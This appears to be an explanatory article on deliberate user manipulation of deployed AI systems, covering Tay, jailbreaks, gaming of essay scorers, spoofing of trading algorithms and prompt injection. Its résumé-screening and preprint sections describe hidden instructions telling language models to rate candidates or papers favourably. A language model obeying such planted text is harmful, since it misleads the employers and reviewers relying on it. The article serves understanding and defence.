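# Hostile and manipulative users as a cause of failures in deployed AI systems

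## When a user causes an AI system to fail

Some failures of artificial intelligence systems happen because people deliberately cause them. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, where it kept learning from the people who wrote to it, and some of them soon got it to post inflammatory messages. Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near misses.

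Events like this one are user-triggered failures, in which someone deliberately uses inputs to make a deployed system (one in real use) do something its operator did not want. A case has to pass three tests to count as one.

- The person acts deliberately.
- The person is not the operator and does not work for the operator.
- The system does something its operator did not want.

Anyone who steers a system in this way is a hostile user, whatever their motive. "Hostile" means only that the user is working against the operator's purpose, whether or not the user is in the right.

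"Deliberately" means that the user intends both the input and its effect on the system. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into swearing meets this test even if nobody is harmed. Evidence of intent is often weak because most of what outsiders know about such cases comes from the press. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, sorted 191 media-reported cases from 2023 and early 2024 by tactic and goal, and they describe their reading of people's motives as an educated guess. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of cases from the AI Incident Database, treats intent as a spectrum and counts a borderline case as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That is a sensible default here too, though it will miss some subtle manipulation.

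The operator is the organisation that puts the system to use, which may not be the one that built it. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. A customer who talks the chatbot into promising a payout has steered it against its operator, the insurer. "User" also has a broad meaning here. It includes a job applicant whose résumé a program ranks and a pedestrian who blocks a delivery robot, because both supply the system with input, even though neither has opened an account with it.

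An AI system can fail to do what its operator wants even when its code runs perfectly. Some social media sites automatically remove a post once enough people have flagged it. If a group flags a post that breaks no rule, the software works as programmed, but the platform loses a post it meant to keep. The glossary by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as "intended by its developer or user". That definition doesn't settle cases where the developer and user want opposite things, as they normally do when a user is hostile or manipulative, so this section counts a result as a failure if it goes against the operator's purpose.

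### Neighbouring cases

Third-party misuse is the use of a working AI tool to harm someone else. In one case that Marchal and colleagues collected, a finance worker transferred $25 million to scammers who had used generated video to pose as the worker's colleagues on a call. The company behind the video tool presumably did not want that either, but the tool produced the kind of footage it produces for every customer, and the finance worker misjudged the input. The third test concerns what the system does, not what people later do with the result.

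Honest users also run into faults. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Beneficiaries filled in a questionnaire honestly, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. Hoffmann reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries, and that the agency and its vendor found the error only when a lawsuit forced them to look.

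Operators can also misuse their own systems. The online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have faced accusations of rigging their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products. If the accusations are true, the systems worked as their operators intended and harmed rival sellers.

One episode can contain both a user-triggered failure and third-party misuse. Criminals have tried dozens of ways of wording requests to get chatbots to write phishing emails. Getting a chatbot past its refusal is a user-triggered failure, and sending the resulting email is third-party misuse. Hoffmann notes that attacks on AI systems often serve to make misuse possible, which is one reason published classifications differ so much. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) lists both deepfakes and the manipulation of chatbots under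 "misuse". Hoffmann lists the manipulation of chatbots under "attacks". He puts both voice cloning and the organised flagging of innocent TikTok posts under "misuse", although only the flagging turns a system against its operator. Marchal and colleagues come closest to the division made here, since they separate tactics that exploit what a generative tool can do from tactics that compromise the tool itself. However, they cover only generative AI, which leaves out trading algorithms and moderation systems that count complaints. A figure for "misuse" from any of these works has to be re-sorted before it can be used to answer a question about hostile users.

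### Four routes into a system

The simplest way for a user to make an AI system fail is through conversation. The user types, speaks or uploads a picture, and the system answers. One person can do this alone, and each attempt costs almost nothing. The user can tell immediately from the answer whether the attempt worked, and can try again if it did not.

Users can also cause failures through material they submit for a system to score, sort or rank, such as an essay, a job application or an email that must pass a spam filter. They usually see only the decision, and may wait weeks for it. Much of what they do is gaming, which means changing what the system measures about them to get a better decision, without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, padding an essay because the scoring program rewards length is gaming, but learning to argue better is not.

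Other systems respond to combined signals from many people. Trading programs react to market orders, navigation apps to phone locations, and moderation systems to complaints. Hostile users can mislead these systems with false or coordinated signals. Spoofing is placing market orders that one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply and demand. Layering is spoofing with several false orders at successive prices. Mass reporting is a coordinated set of complaints meant to make a moderation system remove content or accounts that break no rule. These attacks tend to need many people, accounts or orders, because a single odd signal has little effect among the rest.

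People can also physically interfere with robots and driverless cars. Someone can cover a camera or other sensor, stand in the way or push the machine over without knowing anything about its software. But they have to be there in person, and can usually deal with only one machine at a time.

The routes by which users cause failures can overlap. A sentence hidden in a résumé is submitted material, but if the screening program uses a language model, the sentence may affect the model as though someone had typed it into a chat.

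### Why a system that reacts to people can be steered

A system turns inputs into outputs by a rule, which may be a few lines of code or a neural network with billions of parameters. The operator chooses the rule, or at least the product that contains it, and the user chooses some of the input. If any input leads to an output the operator would object to, a user who searches for it may find it. Ordinary customers are not searching and may never come across it, so a system can do very well on typical inputs and still fail when someone tries to make it fail.

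Most systems also rely on proxies, because they can't directly measure things like the quality of an essay or whether a complaint is justified. They measure length, vocabulary, or the number of people who pressed a button instead. A proxy works as long as it tracks the thing it stands for, and a hostile user can change one without changing the other. Hoffmann describes how antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched the words of a query to the words near a picture, and no such product exists, so the ovens ranked first with no genuine pictures to compete. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse, but it also passes all three tests for a failure caused by a user: the groups acted on purpose, they were not Google, and the search engine showed people something Google did not want to show them.

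Some systems, such as Tay, are easier to steer because they keep learning after launch. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two others in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter so that other malicious emails would get through. VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, received many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and began to misclassify that family. In each case the attackers counted on the operator updating the system with whatever came in. Their input changed the rule the system applied, which also changed the outcome for other people's inputs.

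An operator sets up a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, by writing instructions in ordinary language, known as a system prompt. The software then joins the user's text, or a document the model has fetched, to those instructions. NIST traces many of the security problems of these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

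Operators cannot make their systems ignore user input, since most of these products exist to respond to users. Hoffmann gives the example of a guardrail against phishing emails. A model has no way to determine what the sender intends, so a guardrail strict enough to block phishing will probably block other emails too. She concludes that, with present methods, a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful. Operators therefore have to decide how much steering by users to tolerate, and some do so without realizing it.

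### Terms for attack and testing

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to break its own rules. The definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons, whereas NIST's requires only that the input be intended to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. Someone who persuades a shop's AI assistant to discuss politics, against the shop's instructions, has jailbroken it by NIST's definition but probably not by the report's.

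Prompt injection is text that a language model reads as data but follows as an instruction. NIST calls it indirect when the text sits in a web page, document or email that the model processes for somebody else. The hostile user is then the person who planted the text, and the person using the model may be the victim. Writers do not distinguish consistently between prompt injection and jailbreaking, so a count of one may include some cases of the other. Hoffmann describes jailbreaking as relying on prompt injection, while Marchal and colleagues treat it as a separate tactic that removes a model's safeguards altogether.

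Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker, before or after launch. How much it reveals depends on whether the testers behave like an adaptive attacker, meaning one who observes the defence and changes method until something works. Working once through a fixed list of known tricks is a much weaker test. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that would correspond to roughly 7% per attempt, since 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is about one half. A defence that stops 93 attacks in 100 looks good in a single-attempt test and is worth a coin toss against someone with ten minutes to spare. (Real attempts are not independent, because each refusal tells the attacker something, so the true figure for a first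 try may well be lower.)

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the success rates of prompt-injection attacks had declined over time, as methods for training models to resist them improved. Attackers now need more attempts, but they can still succeed. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, under the same simple assumption, an attacker has about a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 tries, which a program can make very quickly.

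Realized harm is harm that a real party suffered, as opposed to a weakness that researchers demonstrated. Hoffmann mentions experiments showing that attackers could exploit flaws in Tesla's Autopilot to make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. Those experiments established a danger, but no driver ended up in the wrong lane because of a hostile user. An outside researcher who jailbreaks a public chatbot and publishes the result causes a user-triggered failure under the three tests, but usually no realized harm.

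### Motives

Marchal and colleagues recorded goals ranging from profit and harassment to parody and research, "not all of which are necessarily adversarial". Across the wider range of systems, five motives recur: profit, protest, self-defence, amusement and malice. The spammers who worked on Gmail's filter presumably wanted money, and the people who labelled the ovens wanted to hurt people. Some users only want to see whether a chatbot will swear, and others block a robot because they object to having it on their pavement. One person can have several of these motives, and people who act together may not share any.

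Self-defence is the motive that least fits the word "hostile". Artists use a tool called Nightshade to make invisible changes to the pixels of their pictures before posting them online, so that an image model trained on those pictures without permission learns the wrong things. The artists act deliberately, they do not run the model, and its developer does not want the result. The case is borderline under the definition only because the damage happens in training, before the model reaches any user.

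## Gaming of essay scorers and résumé screeners since 1999

An automated essay scorer predicts the mark a human reader would give an essay. It relies on proxies. Ellis Page, who developed the method in the 1960s, gave the example of the share of uncommon words as a proxy for good diction. In February 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs several American admissions tests, began using a program called e-rater to score essays in the business school entrance exam.

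e-rater's developers start with a large set of essays that people have already marked. The program computes the same features for each essay, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks. The score of a new essay is then a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₁f₁₁

Each f is the value of one feature and each w is its weight. In a 2014 collection of its research, ETS lists 11 features for the version it used on the GRE, the general entrance test for American graduate schools. Nine cover the quality of the writing, including grammar, organisation and word complexity. The other two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic. The program's best-known critic is Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at MIT. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains what some of these features measure. "Lexical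 complexity" is the rarity of the words and their average length in letters. "Organisation" and "development" are based on the number and length of the essay's sections.

Scoring essays by adding up feature values works well with ordinary writers, because people who write well under time pressure tend to write more and use a wider vocabulary. In an ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, e-rater's score was within one point of a human reader's on 93% of essays, on a six-point scale, compared with 99% for two human readers. But a writer who raises the value of a feature raises the sum, even if the essay is no better.

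### ETS invites writers to fool its own program

In the ETS study *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked students, linguistics professors and writing assessment specialists to write GRE essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The researchers gave the writers a description of how the program worked, including the cue words it looked for. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers also scored the essays, without knowing what each writer was attempting.

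Writers who tried to get too high a score succeeded with 26 of 30 essays. The program scored 20 of those at least one point higher than the readers did, and three at least three points higher. Writers who tried to get too low a score succeeded with only 10 of 24. The biggest gaps came from repeating the same paragraphs several times and from repeating one paragraph with a few words changed. Essays with faulty logic or rambling also scored too high if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

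Across all 63 essays, e-rater's score was within a point of the readers' scores only about 65% of the time. Its correlation with the individual readers was about 0.4, while the readers' correlation with each other was 0.82. The 93% agreement on ordinary essays was a poor guide to how the program would score people trying to beat it. The 26 successes probably overstate the danger somewhat, because six of them amounted to only half a point and e-rater in those years tended to give scores near the middle of the scale, which would raise the score of a deliberately bad essay anyway.

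ETS concluded that e-rater could misjudge essays if it were the only scorer in an important test. It added filters for off-topic and repetitive writing. Powers, Burstein and colleagues report in *Stumping e-rater* (2014) that later versions send essays with this kind of repetition straight to human raters. When ETS brought e-rater into GRE scoring in 2008, it used the program to check a human reader. If the two disagreed, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from people alone.

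### Nonsense essays and the program that catches them

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard wrote a program called BABEL, short for Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator. The user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL returns a meaningless essay of mostly grammatical sentences full of long, rare words. The team met once a week and finished it in four weeks, working largely from ETS's published description of e-rater. All four scoring engines they could access gave the essays high marks. Education Week (2014) described a demonstration in which one BABEL essay scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile.

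Perelman then paid to submit 38 BABEL essays to e-rater through a GRE practice website. Every essay scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. He had reached that length by shuffling together paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords.

ETS researchers confirmed the weakness on a far larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 essay questions and scored them with the 2014 version of e-rater. Most received a 4 or 5, and none set off the program's existing warnings. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five types of essay task, but the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

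Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from genuine essays with similar e-rater scores. It separated the two kinds perfectly in a test set of 41,260. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams. Their abstract says it flagged 76, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90, or about one essay in 5,000. Human readers had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest mark or no mark. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023.

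Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem nobody has, since no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. He worries about coaching by test preparation companies, which teach students to write at length and memorise impressive words. Cahill and colleagues agree that candidates are unlikely to produce text like BABEL's in an exam. Their classifier easily detects BABEL's essays because the vocabulary is so strange that, on one measure of word rarity, they did not overlap with the genuine ones at all. An essay by a coached student who adds a dozen memorised words would be much more like other students' essays.

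It is less clear how much such a student gains. In another ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Some evidence of gaming comes from real exams, where e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which a person would recognise as slightly off the topic but e-rater would reward. They also found that e-rater overvalued long essays and penalised grammar errors too lightly, so coaching may explain only part of the gap.

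A human reader limits the damage from both nonsense and padded essays. By 2020, according to a web page Perelman quotes, ETS averaged the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed and called in a second reader when they did not. A nonsense essay would therefore go to a second person, while a competent but padded one might gain a fraction of a point. Perelman got his sixes on the practice website, where the program scores essays without a human reader.

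### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

Edgenuity, an online learning platform, came into wide use when schools closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that more than 20,000 American schools were using it six months into the pandemic. In September 2020 the technology site The Verge reported on Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles who had scored 50% on his first history assignment. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, he told his mother, Dana, that the mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, and she realised that no teacher had read them.

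Dana Simmons worked out that Edgenuity's software was looking for keywords from the correct answers it showed at the end of an assignment. Her son began to write two full sentences followed by a list of every relevant word he could think of. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* reports that his list for a question about why Constantinople's location helped the Byzantine Empire included "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India". According to The Independent, Simmons said he got 100% on every assignment from then on. Other students found that they could just paste the question into the answer box.

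Edgenuity's scoring rule was cruder than anything in e-rater. According to the company's website, some questions gave 0% for an answer with no keywords and 100% for an answer with at least one, while others gave a percentage based on how many keywords the answer contained. The Simmons family needed only a few attempts to find a method that worked because, unlike most people whose work a program scores, they got a mark within a second and the correct answers soon afterwards.

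Edgenuity replied that its algorithm was not meant to "supplant" grading by teachers. Teachers could serve as a human check like the one ETS used for the GRE, but most of the students who spoke to The Verge said they had never seen a teacher change a mark the software had given.

### Hidden text in résumés

Many employers receive more applications than they can read, so they use software to sort résumés. Older programs compare the words in a résumé with those in the job advertisement, and applicants have long pasted the advertisement's wording into their résumés to improve the match. Some hide the added words, for instance in white type on a white page, so that the software can extract them but a recruiter will not notice. With newer screeners that use language models, applicants can also hide instructions to the model.

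*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often applicants attempt prompt injection. The researchers examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, including one set that covered six and a half years. They used two detectors. One looks for text too small or too faint to see, then uses a language model to judge whether that text looks like deliberate manipulation. The other compares a picture of the page with the text that software extracts from it.

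About 1% of the résumés contained hidden text meant to influence the screening. The share jumped in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept rising because there were more applications. In more than 90% of cases, the hidden text listed skills or sometimes invented experience rather than giving instructions.

Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection. If only hidden instructions count, their figures imply that fewer than one résumé in 1,000 contained an attempt. Most of the flagged applicants were using the old keyword trick, with the keywords hidden from recruiters. The 1% is also a low estimate of gaming in general, since it leaves out keywords pasted in plain view and whatever the detectors missed. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that the résumés they flagged were mostly genuine cases, but that doesn't mean they found every case.

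It is harder to tell how often hidden text works. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory test with 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. A language model rated each candidate "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match", and an attack counted as successful if it raised the candidate by at least one category. The researchers tried hidden instructions, invisible keywords, invented experience and manipulated job information, each in four places in the profile. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

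Defences helped only a little. Warning the model in its instructions reduced attacks by 10.1% and raised false rejections by 12.5%. Retraining the model to recognise foreign instructions reduced attacks by 15.4% and raised false rejections by 10.4%. Using both methods reduced attacks by 26.3%. These results are better evidence about language models than about hiring, because the experiment paired candidates only with jobs that already roughly suited them, and moving from "potential match" to "strong match" does not guarantee an interview. An employer may also use detectors, as hireEZ now does, or have a recruiter read the shortlist.

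In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported the same trick in academic publishing. It had found 17 research papers, posted online before peer review, that contained hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable assessment. Zhang and colleagues count this among the few prompt injections known to have happened outside a laboratory. The instructions could work only if reviewers had a chatbot assess the papers, which some conferences forbid.

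### When gaming pays

Economists and computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule for deciding who passes. Each person then sees the rule and decides whether to change their features, at a cost that depends on how far they move. A person whose true features are x, and who could present themselves as y, chooses the y that makes

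(value of the decision at y) − (cost of moving from x to y)

as large as possible. They game the rule when the gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose that an exam has a pass mark of 70, that passing is worth 10 points of effort to everyone, and that each point of effort adds one point to a score without improving the work. Someone whose true score is 62 can spend eight points of effort, reach 70 and come out two points ahead. Someone at 55 would have to spend 15 to gain 10, and so doesn't bother. The exam ends up admitting anyone with a true score above 60 who is willing to game it. (At exactly 60 the gain and the cost are equal, and the usual convention is that the person goes ahead.)

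The examiners could respond by raising the pass mark to 80. People who game the exam would then need a true score of 70, which is what the examiners originally wanted. But an honest applicant with a true score of 75 would fail, while a less able one at 72 could pass by gaming the exam for eight extra points. The applicant at 75 could pass by gaining five points the same way, so the new rule pressures people to game the exam even when they deserve to pass. Whatever the pass mark, it is effectively 10 points lower for people who game the exam, so moving it only changes which group the examiners misjudge.

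The problem is worse when gaming takes some applicants less effort than others. If coaching halves the effort needed, a coached applicant can add 20 points for the same 10 points of effort. A pass mark of 80 then admits coached applicants with true scores of 60, whom the higher mark was meant to keep out. Perelman complains that e-rater favours applicants who can afford test preparation. NCTE, the American association of English teachers, likewise warned in its 2013 statement *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* that machine scoring separates students by whether they know the tricks.

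Institutions can make gaming harder instead of moving the pass mark. When ETS began to send repetitive essays to human raters, copying out a paragraph several times became a waste of effort. The best response is to measure things that take as much effort to fake as to do properly, but those tend to be expensive to measure, and institutions adopted the software to save money. Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal decision rule under some assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, but that in general even a good approximation is computationally intractable.

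The model assumes that people know the rule, which was roughly true of ETS's invited writers and of Edgenuity's students once they had seen the answers. Job applicants usually have to guess, but hidden text takes so little effort that a guess can still be worthwhile. If the effort is a tenth of a point and getting through is worth 10 points, a 1% chance of success is enough to justify it. On those numbers, far more than 1% of applicants should be trying it. Presumably many have never heard of the trick, fear being rejected if an employer finds out, or think it is wrong.

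### Cheating or a fair answer

People who defend gaming usually start by criticizing the grader or reviewer. Low (2020), a blogger who reposted The Verge's story, called it "clever - and fair" to game a rigid grading algorithm. The education blog Curmudgucation (2020) argues that a scoring program makes no good-faith effort to read students' work, and so teaches them that a good-faith effort to write is pointless. A reader commenting on Techdirt argued that if marks depend only on whether the right words are there, students who supply them have done what the school asked. A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers containing hidden instructions similarly told Nikkei that the instructions were a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

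The objection to gaming is that it can defeat the purpose of the test and disadvantage other people. Dana Simmons said that her son went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". According to ArtsJournal's *Students Figured Out AI Was Grading Their Work*, one student who used Edgenuity told The Verge that submitting only keywords seemed "a bit cheap", and he tried to make his answers at least half coherent. Mu and colleagues object that hidden text in résumés gives unqualified applicants an unfair advantage and undermines selection on merit. If a firm interviews ten people, an applicant who gets an interview this way takes the place of someone else, who had no say in the firm's choice of software.

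Both sides have a point, but about different cases. A list of keywords in a homework answer is visible to any teacher who opens it, and mainly harms the student. It is hard to call that fraud when the school had in effect promised full marks for one right word. Hidden text in a résumé depends on the employer not seeing it, and the employer's own secrecy does not excuse inventing a job. An applicant who hides a list of skills she really has, because she suspects the software will miss them under other names, falls somewhere in between. She misleads nobody about her abilities, but she gains an advantage over equally able applicants who left their résumés alone.

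The professor's defence has a similar weakness. If the aim was to expose reviewers who break the rules, an instruction to insert an odd but harmless phrase into the review would have been enough. Asking for a favourable assessment also helped the paper, at the expense of authors who had hidden no instructions.

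## False orders that deceive trading algorithms

Many of the programs that trade on financial markets base their decisions on other people's orders. Anyone with a trading account can place an order, and cancelling one usually costs little or nothing. A trader can therefore create a false appearance of demand by placing orders they plan to cancel, then trade at the price the programs have moved. Traders who do this, known as spoofers, can go to prison.

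### The limit order book

An exchange keeps an electronic list of orders waiting to trade, called a limit order book. *From informal markets to Limit Order Book dynamics* calls it the most common infrastructure of markets whose orders everyone can see (2025). A limit order specifies a price. An order to buy is a bid, an order to sell is an offer or ask, and orders at the same price usually trade first come, first served. A market order specifies no price and trades immediately with the best order on the other side, then the next best, until it is filled.

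The cases below mostly involve the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. Its price moves in steps called ticks, each worth a quarter of an index point, or $12.50 per contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) explains that traders see the total number of contracts waiting at each of ten buy prices and ten sell prices. They cannot see who placed the orders, so 600 contracts at one price could come from one trader or from a hundred.

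If far more people are waiting to buy than to sell, the price will probably rise, because buyers will use up the cheapest offers and have to pay more. A program can express this as a single number:

imbalance = (B − S) ÷ (B + S)

B is the number of contracts in the visible bids and S is the number in the visible offers. The result runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to +1, when there are only buyers. A simple algorithm might buy above some positive value and sell below some negative one. The number is a proxy for what people want to trade, and it works as long as they place orders they are willing to have filled.

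### A spoof with numbers

Suppose the best bid for the E-mini is 1,150.00 and the best offer is 1,150.25. The visible bids and the visible offers each total 1,000 contracts, so the imbalance is zero. A trader owns 10 contracts and wants to sell them for more than anyone is bidding.

1. She places a real order to sell 10 contracts at 1,150.75, two ticks above the best offer.
2. She places false bids for 600 contracts at each of three prices just below the best bid. The visible bids now total 2,800 contracts, and the imbalance jumps to about 0.47.
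3. Trading algorithms read this as a rush of buyers. Some buy at 1,150.25 and 1,150.50, and others cancel their own offers at those prices in the hope of selling for more.
4. The price reaches 1,150.75, and one of the algorithms buys her 10 contracts.
5. She cancels the false bids. The imbalance disappears, and the price tends to fall back.

She has sold 10 contracts two ticks higher than she otherwise could have, which earns her an extra $250 (10 contracts × 2 ticks × $12.50). She can then use false offers to push the price down while she buys 10 contracts back. Her scheme also counts as layering because she places her false bids at several successive prices.

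She risks someone selling to her false bids before she cancels them. She would then own 1,800 contracts, worth more than $100 million, and every tick the price fell would cost her $22,500, as much as she gains from 90 successful rounds. A spoofer therefore needs orders big enough to influence how other programs trade, and software that reliably keeps those orders from being filled.

### Michael Coscia and the American ban

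Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader, started spoofing in August 2011, about a month after the ban took effect.

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures. He placed a small order to sell five contracts above the market price, then large buy orders at three rising prices below it. Once the five contracts sold, he placed an order to buy five contracts one tick lower, and large sell orders totalling 184 contracts at higher prices. The price dropped, he bought his five contracts, and his program cancelled the remaining orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him one tick on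 each of the five contracts. In roughly ten weeks he repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

At his trial in 2015, Coscia argued that he had placed real orders that anyone could have traded with while they were open. His lawyers later added that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated him from them. The prosecution cited his fill rates on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where 35.61% of his small orders traded, against 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer who built his software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or sooner if one of them began to trade or the small order was completely filled.

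The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence in August 2017. It held that the ban on spoofing was clear enough because it depends on what the trader intends when placing the order. Traders can legally cancel an order because the market has changed, but Coscia meant to cancel his large orders from the start.

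Other traders described what his orders had cost them. Citadel, a large trading firm, lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour. A witness from a third firm put its losses at probably the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A program buying copper for a manufacturer would also have paid Coscia's artificial price if it had arrived at the wrong moment. Some people may have little sympathy for sophisticated trading firms, and the court itself quoted critics who accuse high-frequency firms of detecting what ordinary investors are about to do and making them pay more for it.

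### Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from London as the only employee of his own company. From late 2008 he hired programmers to automate his spoofing. One program placed four to six very large sell orders, generally starting at least three or four ticks above the best offer. Whenever the market price moved, the program moved all the orders with it, on average within half a second. This kept the orders visible but unlikely to trade, and only 90 of the 19,888 he placed this way traded even in part.

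A second program exploited the exchange's queue. An order that grows by even one contract goes to the back of the queue at its price. When another trader's order of a certain size joined the queue, the program added one contract to Sarao's order, which moved his order behind the new one.

He told a programmer by email that he needed to vary the size of his orders, because people would notice repeated sizes and his spoofing would be pointless. In another email three days later, he complained that other traders kept trading against his spoof orders, which was costing him money.

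On average, the layering program was active for seven minutes at a time with about $129 million of sell orders, and the E-mini fell by a little more than one tick. The drop made his real trades at least 1.7 times as profitable per contract as when he was not spoofing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois put his profit from the program at $9.7 million or more.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sued Navinder Singh Sarao in April 2015, and he settled in November 2016. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he had to give up $12.9 million in gains and pay a $25.7 million penalty, and he may never trade in those markets again. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud.

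### Did he cause the Flash Crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones industrial average was down almost 1,000 points, and the fall had briefly erased $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). Sarao was spoofing that day. The CFTC (2015) charged him almost five years later, alleging that his conduct had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, and he admitted this in the settlement.

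*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the American market regulators CFTC and SEC, had given a different trigger. According to the report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), a large investor, Waddell & Reed, began a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, and buyers were already scarce because of the debt crisis in Greece. As the program sold, volume rose, so it sold faster. Its design assumed that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales, an assumption that could fail without any deception. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

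The case against Sarao has some force. His layering program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes that day, and its orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the visible book. The CFTC argues that this imbalance helped to drive buyers away, and that their loss, together with other events, led to the crash. Algorithms that track such imbalances would presumably have reacted to his orders.

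Several facts count against giving him a large share of the blame. His orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million, about a twentieth of the Waddell & Reed sale, and almost none of them traded. They could discourage buyers, but unlike the big sale, they did not use up any bids. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, but the E-mini kept falling until about 2:45. He also switched on the same program more than 3,600 times over the years, and it normally moved the price by about a tick.

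His admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because he made it in a settlement in which he also promised never to deny the findings. No court heard arguments about what would have happened without him. He probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but the sell program and the shortage of buyers seem to explain the collapse better.

### The Norwegian day traders

Two Norwegians beat a trading algorithm without placing any false orders. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They did not know each other, but both found the same flaw in 2007 and 2008. The broker Timber Hill ran a program that offered to buy and sell shares few other people traded. Whenever someone bought from it, the program raised both its buying and selling prices, no matter how many shares they bought.

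The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how two men profited from the way a trading program set its prices. Each man first bought a fairly large block of shares from the program. He then made a series of small purchases, and the program raised its prices after each one. When its buying price was high enough, he sold everything back to it. Each round usually took a few minutes. One man made 243,000 kroner before fees in 42 rounds, and the other made 156,442 kroner in 30.

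In October 2010 an Oslo court gave the two traders suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated most of the profits. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

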